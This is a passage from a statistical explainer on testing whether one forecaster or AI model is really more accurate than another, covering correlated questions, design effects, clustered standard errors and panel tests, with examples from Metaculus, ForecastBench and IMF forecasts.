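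In simulations with a nominal error rate of 5%, the new test's advantage over the Diebold–Mariano test depended on how the forecasters fitted their models. When they used ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error that the test also used, the Diebold–Mariano test wrongly found a difference in 4% to 7% of samples, so it needed no correction. It did much worse when they used instrumental variables, a method that doesn't minimise squared error. With 50 observations for fitting and 300 forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test was wrong in 45% of samples and the new test in 19%, its worst result and nearly four times the nominal rate. With 500 observations and 50 forecasts, the rates were 15% and 4%.

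It also tests a stricter hypothesis, that the two models are equally good at every moment, so it can reject that hypothesis even when the models tie on average. Because it uses moving windows, it needs forecasts in time order, which a benchmark of unrelated questions doesn't have.

### Can anyone predict which forecaster will do better?

Giacomini and White also wanted to help people choose between two forecasters for next month. Their conditional hypothesis is that nothing known today helps predict which of the two will be more accurate. To test it, an analyst checks whether the loss differential is related to variables known beforehand, such as the state of the economy or the previous differential. If it is, the analyst can use the relationship to predict the next differential and pick the forecaster with the lower predicted loss.

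The trouble is that this hypothesis is almost never true. For forecasts f and g of an outcome y, the difference in squared errors is

(y − f)² − (y − g)² = (g − f)(2y − f − g)

Both forecasts are known today, so if they differ, their expected squared errors are equal only when the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. Giacomini and White derived this condition themselves and used it to generate data for their simulations. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, point out that the condition is odd, because when f and g contain estimation errors, the expected outcome would have to depend on those errors. They prove that the condition fails whenever the outcome depends on more of the past than the forecasters' data window covers, as it does in many standard economic models.

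McCracken (2020), in a follow-up to his 2019 paper, gives the example of inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan. The hypothesis requires expected inflation to equal the average of the two banks' forecasts every month. If the hypothesis also held for Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would have to publish identical forecasts.

The same paper offers a partial defence by constructing a case in which the hypothesis is true and the test has close to the right error rate for forecasts one period ahead. But the case is contrived, because the outcome has to depend equally on each of a fixed number of past values, and the forecaster's window has to contain exactly that number. The test also has little power to detect a mismatch between these numbers. With a window of 25 values where the hypothesis required 75, it detected the mismatch in 15% of samples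 of 175 forecasts and 49% of samples of 1,000.

We learn very little from failing to reject the conditional hypothesis, because it was probably false from the start. The regression behind the test is still useful for estimating how much the gap changes with conditions, as long as its standard errors allow for autocorrelation.

### What happens when a forecaster stops learning

Another criticism applies even to the simpler hypothesis that two methods tie on average. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, reports a case where this hypothesis is true but the test statistic grows without limit. The 2019 paper gives the details, using the two forecasters from the start of this section.

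Let μ be 0.2, so that A and B both have an expected loss of 1.04. B now estimates μ once, from 25 values, and never updates the estimate. If those values happen to average 0.3, B's expected loss on every later question is 1.01, which is 0.03 lower than A's. If they average 0.5, it is 1.09, which is 0.05 higher. In either case, the test is certain to find a difference given enough forecasts, even though the two methods tie on average over all the samples B might have drawn.

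This example meets Diebold's assumption of covariance stationarity, so the assumption isn't quite sufficient. The correlation between differentials also has to fade as they get further apart, and here it never does.

If B instead re-estimates μ from the latest values each time, the correlation fades, but slowly, because successive estimates share most of their data. Zhu and Timmermann simulated this case with skewed noise, a window of ten values and 1,000 forecasts. At a nominal 5% level, Giacomini and White's statistic gave false positives in 19% of samples, and a Diebold–Mariano test with a standard allowance for autocorrelation gave them in 13%. Zhu and Timmermann recommend cutting the series into a few long blocks and running a t-test on the block averages. With two blocks, the false positive rate was 5%. However, a t-test on two numbers is significant only if the statistic exceeds 12.7,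 so its power must be low.

### AI systems that change from run to run

A released AI model is like the forecaster who estimated only once. Its developer trained it on one set of data with one set of random choices. A test with enough questions can show that this model beats another, but no number of questions can show that the developer's training recipe is better. Someone would have to train several models with each recipe to show that.

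Prompts raise the same problem. Suppose an evaluator asks two models n questions, words each question in m different ways, and runs every version k times. The variance of the average loss differential is then roughly

V(question)/n + V(prompt)/m + V(run)/(n × m × k)

V(question) is the variance of the expected differential from one question to another. V(prompt) is the variance that comes from a style of prompt favouring one model across all questions. V(run) is the variance from repeating the same prompt, and if the two models' runs are independent, it is the sum of their separate run variances. (A prompt may also suit some questions better than others, which adds a term divided by n × m.)

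More runs reduce only the last term. In the following invented example, each model's answers are either right or wrong, and the standard deviations are 20 percentage points across questions, 1 across prompts and 30 across runs.

| Questions | Prompts | Runs of each prompt | Answers per model | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 2.74 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.97 |
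| 200 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.86 |
| 200 | 1 | 100 | 20,000 | 1.74 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.52 |

Going from one run to five reduces the standard error a lot. After 15 runs, even an unlimited number of further runs would reduce it by less than 5%. Running five prompts once each works almost as well as running a single prompt 100 times, with a twentieth as many runs, and adding new questions works even better.

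An evaluator who uses a single prompt can't estimate the prompt term from the data, and the usual standard error leaves it out. With 10,000 questions and one run, the calculated standard error in this example would be 0.36 points, while the true one is 1.06. If the two models were equally good on average across prompts, the test would still declare a difference about half the time. That is a mistake if the claim is about prompts in general, but a company that will only ever use this one prompt can drop the prompt term, because its forecasting method, in Giacomini and White's sense, includes the prompt.

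Evaluators must also decide whether to average the scores or the forecasts. Suppose two runs give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. The Brier losses are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The averaged forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.09. The 0.10 estimates how well a single run does, while the 0.09 is the loss of a different forecaster that always averages two runs.

Changing a model's version mid-contest can hide real differences. Suppose a model trails its rival by 0.02 on the first 60% of the questions, and the developer replaces it with a new version that leads by 0.03 on the rest. The average differential is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test will probably not detect a difference, although neither version was equal to the rival. An evaluator who recorded the date of the change can add it to the regression, as Diebold suggests for recessions, and estimate a separate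 gap for each version.

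## Why do correlated questions make a gap look more certain than it is?

In 2024 Metaculus asked forecasters whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with clade I mpox, a viral disease, before 2025. If the disease spread, many answers would be yes, and if it stayed contained, most would be no. A forecaster who judged the spread correctly would do well on most of the 15 questions. If a test treats the questions as unrelated, it counts that one good judgment many times.

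The 15 questions still provide more information than one, because the countries differ. The amount of extra information depends on the correlation between the loss differentials, and even a weak correlation can make a large difference.

### How questions come to be correlated

Often a single event, called a common shock, affects many questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI system in September 2024 that forecasts US politics and economics for 2025, including whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. The result of the November presidential election affects many of these questions. Paleka and colleagues add that a shock as large as the COVID-19 pandemic would probably affect nearly every question about the real world.

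Organisers also ask about the same quantity more than once. Metaculus asked its bots, for example, whether US GDP growth would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. It also asked about the net favourability of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on both 1 September and 1 October. In the same tournament, one bot lost more than 25 points on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms. When Metaculus gave correlated questions less weight throughout the tournament, that bot rose from 13th place to 6th.

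Answers to questions built from one data source also tend to be correlated. The benchmark introduced in *ForecastBench* (2024) generates many of its questions from public databases. Of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulate, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and followed one of two templates. Another 509 asked whether a particular stock's price would rise, so a market crash would make the answer to most of them no.

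Questions can also be correlated because their time windows overlap. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes how the benchmark takes up to eight forecasts on each question built from a database. One template asks whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecasts are due, so every later date is compared with the same starting temperature. Suppose the temperatures on the starting date and two later dates are independent draws from one distribution. Both answers are yes if the starting date is the coldest of the three, which has probability 1/3. For unrelated questions, the probability would be 1/4. The two answers therefore have a correlation of 1/3, even though the two later temperatures are independent.

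If the forecasters already knew the starting temperature, this correlation would disappear. Only what they don't yet know can make the questions move together.

### The design effect

Suppose there are n questions, the loss differential on each has variance σ², and every pair of differentials has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

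nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the usual variance for unrelated questions. The second is the design effect, a term from survey research, where people from the same village often give similar answers. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of questions, which is the number of independent questions that would provide the same information. If the correlations differ between pairs, the formula still works with their average, as long as the variances are equal.

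In many contests the questions fall into clusters, and each question is correlated only with others in its cluster. The n inside the square brackets is then the cluster size. Take 200 questions in 40 clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 questions carry as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, or 1.73. A t-value of 2.5 falls to about 1.4, and the p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.15.

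### The limit set by a common shock

A much smaller correlation reduces the effective number of questions more if it links every pair of questions. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.05 throughout, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the effective number of questions is about 17. Adding 900 more questions from the same period raises it only to 19.6, and it can never exceed 20 however many are added.

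Rearranging the variance of the average shows why:

σ²(1 − ρ)/n + σ²ρ

More questions shrink the first term and leave the second untouched, so the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between every pair | 50 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |

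The same arithmetic applies when an AI model rates one answer several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten such ratings carry as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89.

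What does shrink the second term is a new period with its own shock. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give the variance of a forecaster's accuracy over N states in each of T elections:

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Both terms fall as the number of elections grows. With a correlation of 0.05, ten periods of 100 questions each are equivalent to 168 independent questions, compared with 19.6 for 1,000 questions in a single period.

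Grimmer and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the 2020 election model of the website FiveThirtyEight was exactly right, including its correlations between states. They counted how many elections it would take to distinguish that model from its rivals by their Brier scores on individual states. Telling it apart from *The Economist*'s forecast took 21 elections, or 84 years and more than 1,000 state results. This is partly because of correlation and partly because many states are so safe that serious forecasters hardly disagree about them. Splitting the states into counties would add little, because a polling error in one county probably affects its neighbours too.

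The analyst also can't detect the problem from a single period's data. The usual standard error is calculated from the spread of the differentials around their average, but a shock that moves all of them equally shifts the average without changing the spread. On average, the estimate therefore captures only the first term of the variance. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the true standard error is 2.5 times the calculated one. If the differentials are normally distributed, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% will then produce a significant difference between equally good forecasters about 43% of the time.

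### When correlated outcomes matter

Correlated outcomes don't always produce correlated differentials. If A gives a probability of a, B gives b, and the outcome is y, the difference between their Brier scores is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)y

With the forecasts held fixed, only the last term is random. The covariance of the differentials on questions 1 and 2 is therefore

4 × (a₁ − b₁) × (a₂ − b₂) × Cov(y₁, y₂)

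The forecasters' disagreements matter as much as the outcomes. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) shows that differences in many other scores are also linear in the outcome. For the logarithmic loss, the disagreement is the difference in log odds, and the factor of 4 disappears. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

Pairing the two forecasters' results on each question removes the difficulty they share. If both gave every country a 10% chance of mpox, for example, their disagreements would be zero, and so would the covariances of those disagreements, however widely the disease spread.

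Pairing doesn't remove the effect of one forecaster giving consistently higher probabilities. If A's probability is higher than B's for all 15 countries, the product of their disagreements is positive for every pair of countries. A then looks better than B on most of the questions if there is an outbreak, and worse on most of them if the disease is contained. If A is higher for some countries and lower for others, the positive and negative covariances partly cancel.

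The next table shows how much the lean matters for 100 questions when every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2. The forecasters disagree by the same amount on every question, and every outcome has the same variance.

| Share of questions on which A's probability is higher | Design effect | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 75% | 5.8 | 17 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 63 |
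| 50% | 0.8 | 125 |

In the second row, the differentials have an average correlation of just under 0.05, about the same as in the earlier example. So a correlation that sounds negligible can arise when outcomes are moderately related and one forecaster gives the higher probability on three questions out of four. In the last row, the shock helps A on half the questions and hurts A on the other half, so the contest is slightly more informative than one with 100 independent questions.

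Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, reach a similar condition for economic forecasts. In their model, each country's loss differential has its own sensitivity to a common shock. The shock keeps the variance above a fixed minimum if the sensitivities don't average out to zero. They found strong evidence of common shocks when they compared OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries, and IMF inflation forecasts for 127 countries with a naive benchmark. Analysts therefore can't assume that the sensitivities will cancel in real comparisons.

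The covariance formula treats the forecasts as fixed, so it accounts only for luck in the outcomes. To draw conclusions about future questions, we also need to account for skill that varies by topic. A forecaster who understands conflict statistics may beat a rival on most of the ACLED questions but lose to the same rival on stock prices. The differentials within each topic are then correlated even if the outcomes aren't.

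The tests in *ForecastBench* assume independent questions. *ForecastBench* acknowledges that this may overstate confidence if accuracy is correlated within topics, but cites the variety of its sources as partial reassurance. Variety lowers the average correlation, though perhaps not by enough. According to Dominus, each round now has 250 questions generated from five databases. If each database supplied 50 questions, and differentials from the same database had a correlation of just 0.05, the design effect would be 3.45, making the 250 questions equivalent to about 72 independent ones, before any allowance for asking the same question about several dates.

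### An election example

Suppose a contest has 20 questions about US policy in the year after a presidential election. The election is a toss-up. Each policy has an 80% chance of going ahead if the Republican wins and a 20% chance if the Democrat wins. Given the winner, the outcomes are independent. Before the election, each question therefore has a true probability of 50%, and any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.36.

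A forecasts 60% on every question and B forecasts 40%. Both are ten points from the true probability of 50%, so they are equally accurate. A's loss is 0.20 lower than B's on every policy that goes ahead and 0.20 higher on every policy that doesn't.

If the Republican wins, about 16 of the 20 policies go ahead. A then leads by an average of 0.12, and a paired t-test gives a t-value of −3.3 and a p-value of 0.004. If the Democrat wins, the result is the same with B ahead. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.36 = 7.84, so the 20 questions carry as much information as 2.6 independent ones. At the 5% level, the paired t-test will show a significant difference between these equally good forecasters about 80% of the time, and which one appears better will nearly always depend on who wins the election.

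The organisers can't fix this by rewording half the questions. Changing "Will tariffs rise?" to "Will tariffs fail to rise?" reverses the sign of both the disagreement and the outcome's covariance with the others, so their product stays the same. But if A says 60% on ten of the original questions and 40% on the other ten, while B does the opposite, neither forecaster leans towards one candidate. The design effect then falls to 0.64, so the 20 questions are equivalent to 31 independent ones.

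Questions about who will win behave differently, because their outcomes are mutually exclusive and so have negative covariances. Suppose there are only two candidates, and A gives the Republican 60% and the Democrat 40%, while B gives them 40% and 60%. A and B disagree in opposite directions on the two questions, and the outcomes have a correlation of −1, so the covariance of the differentials is positive. The two differentials are identical, so the second question adds no information.

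With three candidates, the covariance can have either sign. Suppose three equally strong candidates are competing for a party's nomination:

| Candidate | A's forecast | B's forecast | Disagreement (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
| Y | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
| Z | 20% | 40% | −20 points |

A is higher on both X and Y, and at most one of them can win, so those two differentials have a negative covariance. The differentials for X and Z have a positive covariance, and so do those for Y and Z. Overall the design effect is 1.5, so the three questions carry as much information as two independent ones.

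When there is one question for each of several equally likely winners, and each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, the effective number of questions is only one less than the actual number. Metaculus gives the example of 64 questions about which team will win a college basketball championship, and its weighting formula counts them as about six. If the teams were equally strong, the covariance formula would count them as 63. A low weight may still be sensible, because questions about long shots usually separate forecasters less than questions with even odds. The normal approximation is also poor here, because only one of the 64 answers can be yes.

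### Why the correction for serial correlation doesn't help

The lag window in the Diebold–Mariano test depends on the number of periods between differentials. Twenty policy questions asked on the same day have no periods between them, so an analyst would have to put them in an arbitrary order, such as alphabetically or by length, and each order would give a different standard error.

Akgun and colleagues describe an estimator for countries that replaces time with geographic or economic distance. It requires a distance for every pair of countries and works only if correlation fades with distance. This condition can fail when a common shock links distant countries as strongly as close ones.

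The analyst also cannot estimate the correlation from a single round if it is the same for every pair of questions. The calculation uses deviations from the average differential, and subtracting the average removes the shared part of the shock. With n questions, the estimated correlation between pairs will be close to −1/(n − 1), whatever the true value. With 100 questions, it will be about −0.01 even if the true correlation is 0.5. The lag window will therefore usually add almost nothing to the variance estimate, whatever order the analyst puts the questions in.

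Time order helps with correlated questions when forecasters answer them one after another and learn each result before making the next forecast. Lai and colleagues base their confidence intervals on this case. They compare each outcome with its true probability given everything that happened beforehand. The differences are uncorrelated even if the outcomes are related, because the later probabilities already reflect the earlier results. The resulting interval is for the average expected difference in score between the forecasters on the questions asked, so it doesn't cover variation in skill on future topics.

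*Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) applies this theory to basketball and notes that genuine forecasts, which use only past information, almost always meet the condition. Forecasters who predict 100 games one at a time can learn from a star player's injury and adjust. If they submit all 100 forecasts before the season starts, the injury can affect many of the differentials together. The analyst then needs information beyond the scores, such as which games involve the same team or how the forecasters did in other seasons. Clustered standard errors and panel tests are ways to use that information.

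## Which tests stay valid when questions are correlated?

One remedy for correlated questions requires the analyst to guess how strongly they are correlated. Others require only a list of which questions belong together, or results from several periods.

We can try these tests on the election example from the previous section, which has 20 policy questions whose outcomes depend on who wins. Two equally accurate forecasters, A and B, lean towards opposite candidates. At the 5% level, an ordinary paired t-test finds a significant difference between them about 80% of the time, whereas a valid test would find one 5% of the time.

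### Giving related questions less weight

In 2024, Metaculus gave related questions less weight in its comparison of bots with professional forecasters. A question counted fully the first time it was asked, then as 1/2, 1/3 and so on when repeated. In a group of N logically related questions, each had a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Staff used their judgment to set the weights of questions that were merely similar. About 40% of all questions kept their full weight, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

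The t-test then uses the sum of the weights, W, in place of the number of questions. The standard error is the weighted standard deviation divided by √W, and the critical value comes from a t distribution with W − 1 degrees of freedom. In the last quarter of 2024, the bots and the professionals answered 122 of the same questions, whose weights summed to 96. Metaculus estimated that the professionals led by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 18.8. If all 122 questions had carried full weight, with the same average and spread, the lead would have been barely significant.

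Any such weight implies some correlation between the questions in a group. If every pair of questions in a group of N has correlation ρ, and the groups are independent, the standard error is right when each group's weight is 1/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], the inverse of its design effect. Setting this weight equal to the formula above gives the correlation that the formula assumes.

| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied correlation |
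|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |

There is no reason for the formula to treat questions in large groups as much less related than questions in pairs. It also gives every pair of forecasters the same weights, although the correlation between loss differentials depends on how the two forecasters disagree. Metaculus acknowledged that its method doesn't capture the full covariance between questions.

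The weighted t-test also ignores correlation between groups, which matters more. If the organisers treat the 20 policy questions as one group, each has a weight of 0.21 and together they count as 4.2 questions. The test then finds a false difference about 7% of the time, down from 80%. But organisers might well sort the questions into five policy areas of four. The total weight is then 9.3, and the test finds a false difference about 41% of the time, because the election links all five areas.

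In later seasons, Metaculus dropped the weights from the main comparison. In the second quarter of 2025, it still gave some of the bots' questions a lower weight, but every question shared with the professionals had a weight of 1. In spring 2026, it again used an ordinary t interval and counted each of the 99 shared questions as one full observation.

This loss is smaller than it sounds, because in the 2025 round the organisers drew the professionals' 96 questions more or less at random from the bots' 348. Both questions in a related pair would therefore reach the shared set only about 8% of the time. Random selection breaks up small groups of related questions, but it can't remove the correlation caused by a shock that affects every question.

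### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors let the data determine the correlation. The analyst decides only which questions belong together. With n questions, loss differentials d and an average differential d̄, the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over clusters of (Σ of (d − d̄) within the cluster)²]

The analyst adds up the deviations within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Here are 12 invented questions on four topics, with an average differential of −0.04:

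| Topic | Loss differentials (A − B) | Sum of deviations | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | −0.10, −0.14, −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.0324 |
| Shares | +0.04, +0.02, 0.00 | +0.18 | 0.0324 |
| Weather | −0.08, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Health | −0.02, +0.02, −0.06 | +0.06 | 0.0036 |

The squares add up to 0.072, so the clustered standard error is √0.072/12 = 0.022, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.016. The clustered one is larger because the deviations within a topic mostly have the same sign, so they build up when they are added together before squaring. If they were unrelated, they would mostly cancel and the two standard errors would be similar.

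Miller recommended this method for AI benchmarks and showed how much it can matter. These are the standard errors, in points, of Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What related questions share | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | A mathematics problem, in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

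DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three, which helps explain the difference between them. On DROP, the ordinary formula gives a confidence interval a third as wide as it should be. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow.

The ratios apply to the scores of single models. Pairing cancels part of the effect of a hard passage, so the ratio for the gap between two models may be smaller, and it has to be calculated from the differences between their scores.

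Practice has been slow to follow. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a software library for comparing language models, says that the statistics were available but a standard, tested implementation built around the data that evaluations produce was still missing. Every routine in the library is, by its own account, decades old. (The paper links Miller's threefold ratio to repeated answers to the same question, but the ratio came from different questions about the same passage.)

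#### Who draws the clusters?

Forecasting questions don't fall into obvious clusters the way questions in a reading test do when they share a passage. An analyst of *ForecastBench* could treat all the forecasts on one question as a cluster, or all the questions from one database, or all the questions from one round. The formula sets every correlation between clusters to zero, so it misses some of the correlation if the clusters are too small. An analyst can check for this by calculating the standard error with small clusters and then with larger ones, because if it grows, the small clusters were too small.

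Clusters can also overlap, as when questions are grouped by both topic and month. Two-way clustering handles this by adding the variance estimate clustered by topic to the one clustered by month, then subtracting the estimate clustered by topic-month combination, which would otherwise be counted twice. The method needs many topics and many months.

Large clusters bring a different problem, which is that there are few of them. In the extreme case of a single cluster, the deviations add up to zero and so does the standard error. With a handful of clusters, it is usually too small and always imprecise. If the clusters are equally large and their averages are normally distributed, the usual threshold of 1.96 gives these error rates:

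| Clusters | False positives at a nominal 5% | Correct threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 12.71 |
| 5 | 15% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 6% | 2.01 |

With G clusters, the usual correction is to multiply the standard error by √[G/(G − 1)] and take the threshold from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, as in the last column. When the clusters are the same size, this is equivalent to a t-test on the cluster averages. In the example with four topics, the ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.03 and the corrected clustered test gives 0.22. The correction is less reliable when clusters differ greatly in size, because one large cluster can dominate the sum.

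Adjusting for the number of clusters doesn't help if the clusters aren't independent. When the 20 policy questions are clustered into five areas, the adjusted test still finds a false difference about 71% of the time, because the questions within each area are related only through the election, which affects every area.

### Resampling whole clusters

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many artificial data sets from the real one. The ordinary version draws questions one at a time, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. The middle 95% of the averages from a few thousand such data sets form a 95% confidence interval. Like the ordinary standard error, the ordinary bootstrap assumes that questions are independent.

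A cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters of related questions instead of single questions, so the correlation within each cluster carries over into every artificial data set. For a time series, a block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive periods. The blocks have to be longer than the correlation lasts, but the longer they are, the fewer there are to draw from. Sixty months of data contain only five non-overlapping one-year blocks.

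Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average because a formula gives the answer directly. Bootstrapping is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as a median or a rank.

With few clusters, the bootstrap produces intervals that are too narrow, as the uncorrected formula does. With five equal clusters, its interval is typically less than two thirds as wide as the one from the t distribution. More bootstrap repetitions don't help, because there are still only five clusters.

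Metaculus checked its weighted t-test against a weighted bootstrap. Each bootstrap sample drew questions with probability proportional to their weights, and the number drawn equalled the sum of the weights. The staff expected the bootstrap to give wider intervals than the t-test, but most were narrower. For one bot, the t-test interval ran from −14 to 28 and the bootstrap interval from −8 to 20. Metaculus chose the t-test as its standard method because it was more conservative, especially for bots with few questions. If a bot has only five scores and all are positive, every bootstrap average is also positive, so the interval excludes zero even though five questions are little evidence.

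With dozens of questions, the two methods should agree closely, so the calculations may have differed in some other way. In any case, this bootstrap couldn't have revealed a problem with correlation, because it drew questions one at a time, which separates related questions, and its only allowance for correlation was the same weights.

### Averaging within each period

If the same two forecasters compete in several periods, the analyst can allow for any correlation within a period. Economists call such data a panel, meaning data on many units, such as countries, in each of many periods. Two papers develop versions of the Diebold–Mariano test for panels: *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2024; earlier version 2020) and *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023).

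Both include the same simple procedure, in which the analyst averages the loss differentials across all units in each period, then runs the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test on the series of averages.

A shock that affects every unit in a period moves that period's average. Shocks differ between periods, so they add to the spread of the averages, which the test can measure. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know which units are related or how strongly, but the sample size is now the number of periods.

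The test also needs the correlation between periods to fade as they get further apart, and enough periods to estimate the correlation that remains. For short panels, Qu and colleagues propose splitting the periods into K blocks, averaging within each block, and running a t-test on the K averages with K − 1 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, this t-test is valid with as few as two blocks, provided the block averages are independent and roughly normal. The blocks can have different variances, which makes the t-test more conservative.

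In the election example, suppose A leans Republican and B leans Democratic across five elections, each with 20 new policy questions. A t-test on the five averages finds a false difference about 6% of the time, nearly always when the same party wins all five elections.

An analyst can also split the units instead of the periods, for example into regions, and run a t-test on the regions' averages over time. This test requires the regions to be independent. If they aren't, Qu and colleagues suggest first transforming the data so that the regions are uncorrelated. The analyst estimates the regions' covariance matrix from their averages in each period, then multiplies the data by the inverse square root of that matrix.

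The simulations compare these tests at a nominal error rate of 5% when both forecasters are equally good. In the first column, two common shocks drive the loss differentials. In the second, there are no common shocks, but the forecast errors are strongly correlated over time and the panel has 50 periods.

| Test | Common shocks | Strong correlation over time |
|---|---|---|
| Treats units as independent | 45–80% | about 25% |
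| Diebold–Mariano test on period averages | 6–7% with 50 periods | about 25% |
| t-test on blocks of time | about 5% | about 5% |
| t-test on groups of units | 50–80% | about 5% |
| t-test on decorrelated groups | about 5% | about 5% |

Averaging within each period handles common shocks but not correlation over time. Even with 1,000 periods, the Diebold–Mariano test on period averages had an error rate of 11–13% in the second case. The t-test on blocks of time did well in both cases, and it generally had at least as much power as the other tests that had correct error rates. Decorrelating the groups reduced power.

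Akgun and colleagues object that a t-test on group averages can miss real differences. If one forecaster is better for rich countries and the other is better for poor countries by the same amount, the group averages cancel and the t-test finds no difference. Akgun and colleagues therefore propose a joint test that combines the squared group averages, so that opposite signs can't cancel, and they report good results in their own simulations. But in simulations by Qu and colleagues with 50 periods and only moderate correlation over time, the version of the joint test that allows for common shocks gave false positives in 25–57% of samples. That version needs a longer record than most forecasting contests have.

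### The IMF against private forecasters

Qu and colleagues used their tests to compare the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation from 1990 to 2019 with those from Consensus Economics, a London firm that surveys private forecasters. About 85 countries appeared in both sets, which included spring and autumn forecasts for the current year and the next.

For economic growth, none of the overall tests showed a significant difference at any horizon. For current-year inflation, the IMF was significantly more accurate, with p-values of 0.01 or less on the pooled test. Its advantage came from Latin America, the former Soviet states, and a combined group of developing economies in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. For next-year inflation, the pooled test favoured the IMF only at the 5% or 10% level, and none of the tests on regional groups was significant.

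In the two comparisons from the previous section, Akgun and colleagues found no significant difference between the IMF's and the OECD's growth forecasts, but they did find one between the IMF's inflation forecasts and the naive benchmark, especially before the 2008 financial crisis.

One of the strongest-looking results in Qu and colleagues doesn't hold up. It compares the IMF's growth forecasts for the next year with those of a simple statistical model, using three blocks of time: before, during and after the financial crisis. The randomization test flips the signs of the block averages in every possible combination and counts how often the total is further from zero than the actual total.

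Three blocks have only eight combinations of signs. If all three averages have the same sign, no combination gives a larger total, so the p-value is zero. The paper reports p-values below 0.01 and calls them very strong evidence. But between two equally good forecasters, three independent averages all have the same sign a quarter of the time. At least six blocks are needed before agreement among all of them has a probability below 5%. (For the autumn forecasts, the ordinary pooled test also favoured the IMF, with a p-value of 0.01.)

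### 126 errors or 66,068

The choice of sample size can determine a test's result. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compared methods for predicting monthly sales at Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians. The benchmark was the company's own method, which starts with sales from the same month a year earlier and adjusts them for recent momentum.

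The Diebold–Mariano test pooled 126 errors from forecasts of the market's total sales. It found none of the 18 rivals significantly better than the company's method and ten significantly worse. When the methods predicted the sales of 1,887 individual customers, the test pooled 66,068 errors, and 23 of 24 comparisons were significant, most with p-values below 0.0001. In these comparisons, 19 of the rivals were better.

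Islam and Mohammed attribute the contrast to the amount of error pooled, but the forecasting task changed too. Individual customers' swings largely cancel in the market total, which leaves a smooth seasonal series that suits the company's method. Among the same 19 methods on the same forecast dates, the company's method ranked second on the market total and 17th on individual customers. Some of the other methods really were better at forecasting individual customers.

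Still, the tiny p-values from the pooled test are unreliable, because customers share calendar months and a change in demand affects many of them at once. If every pair of the 66,068 error differences had a correlation of 0.001, the design effect would be 67, and the data would contain as much information as fewer than 1,000 independent error differences. A t-value of 5 would fall to 0.6. The test's small-sample correction doesn't solve this, because it deals with correlation over time, not between customers.

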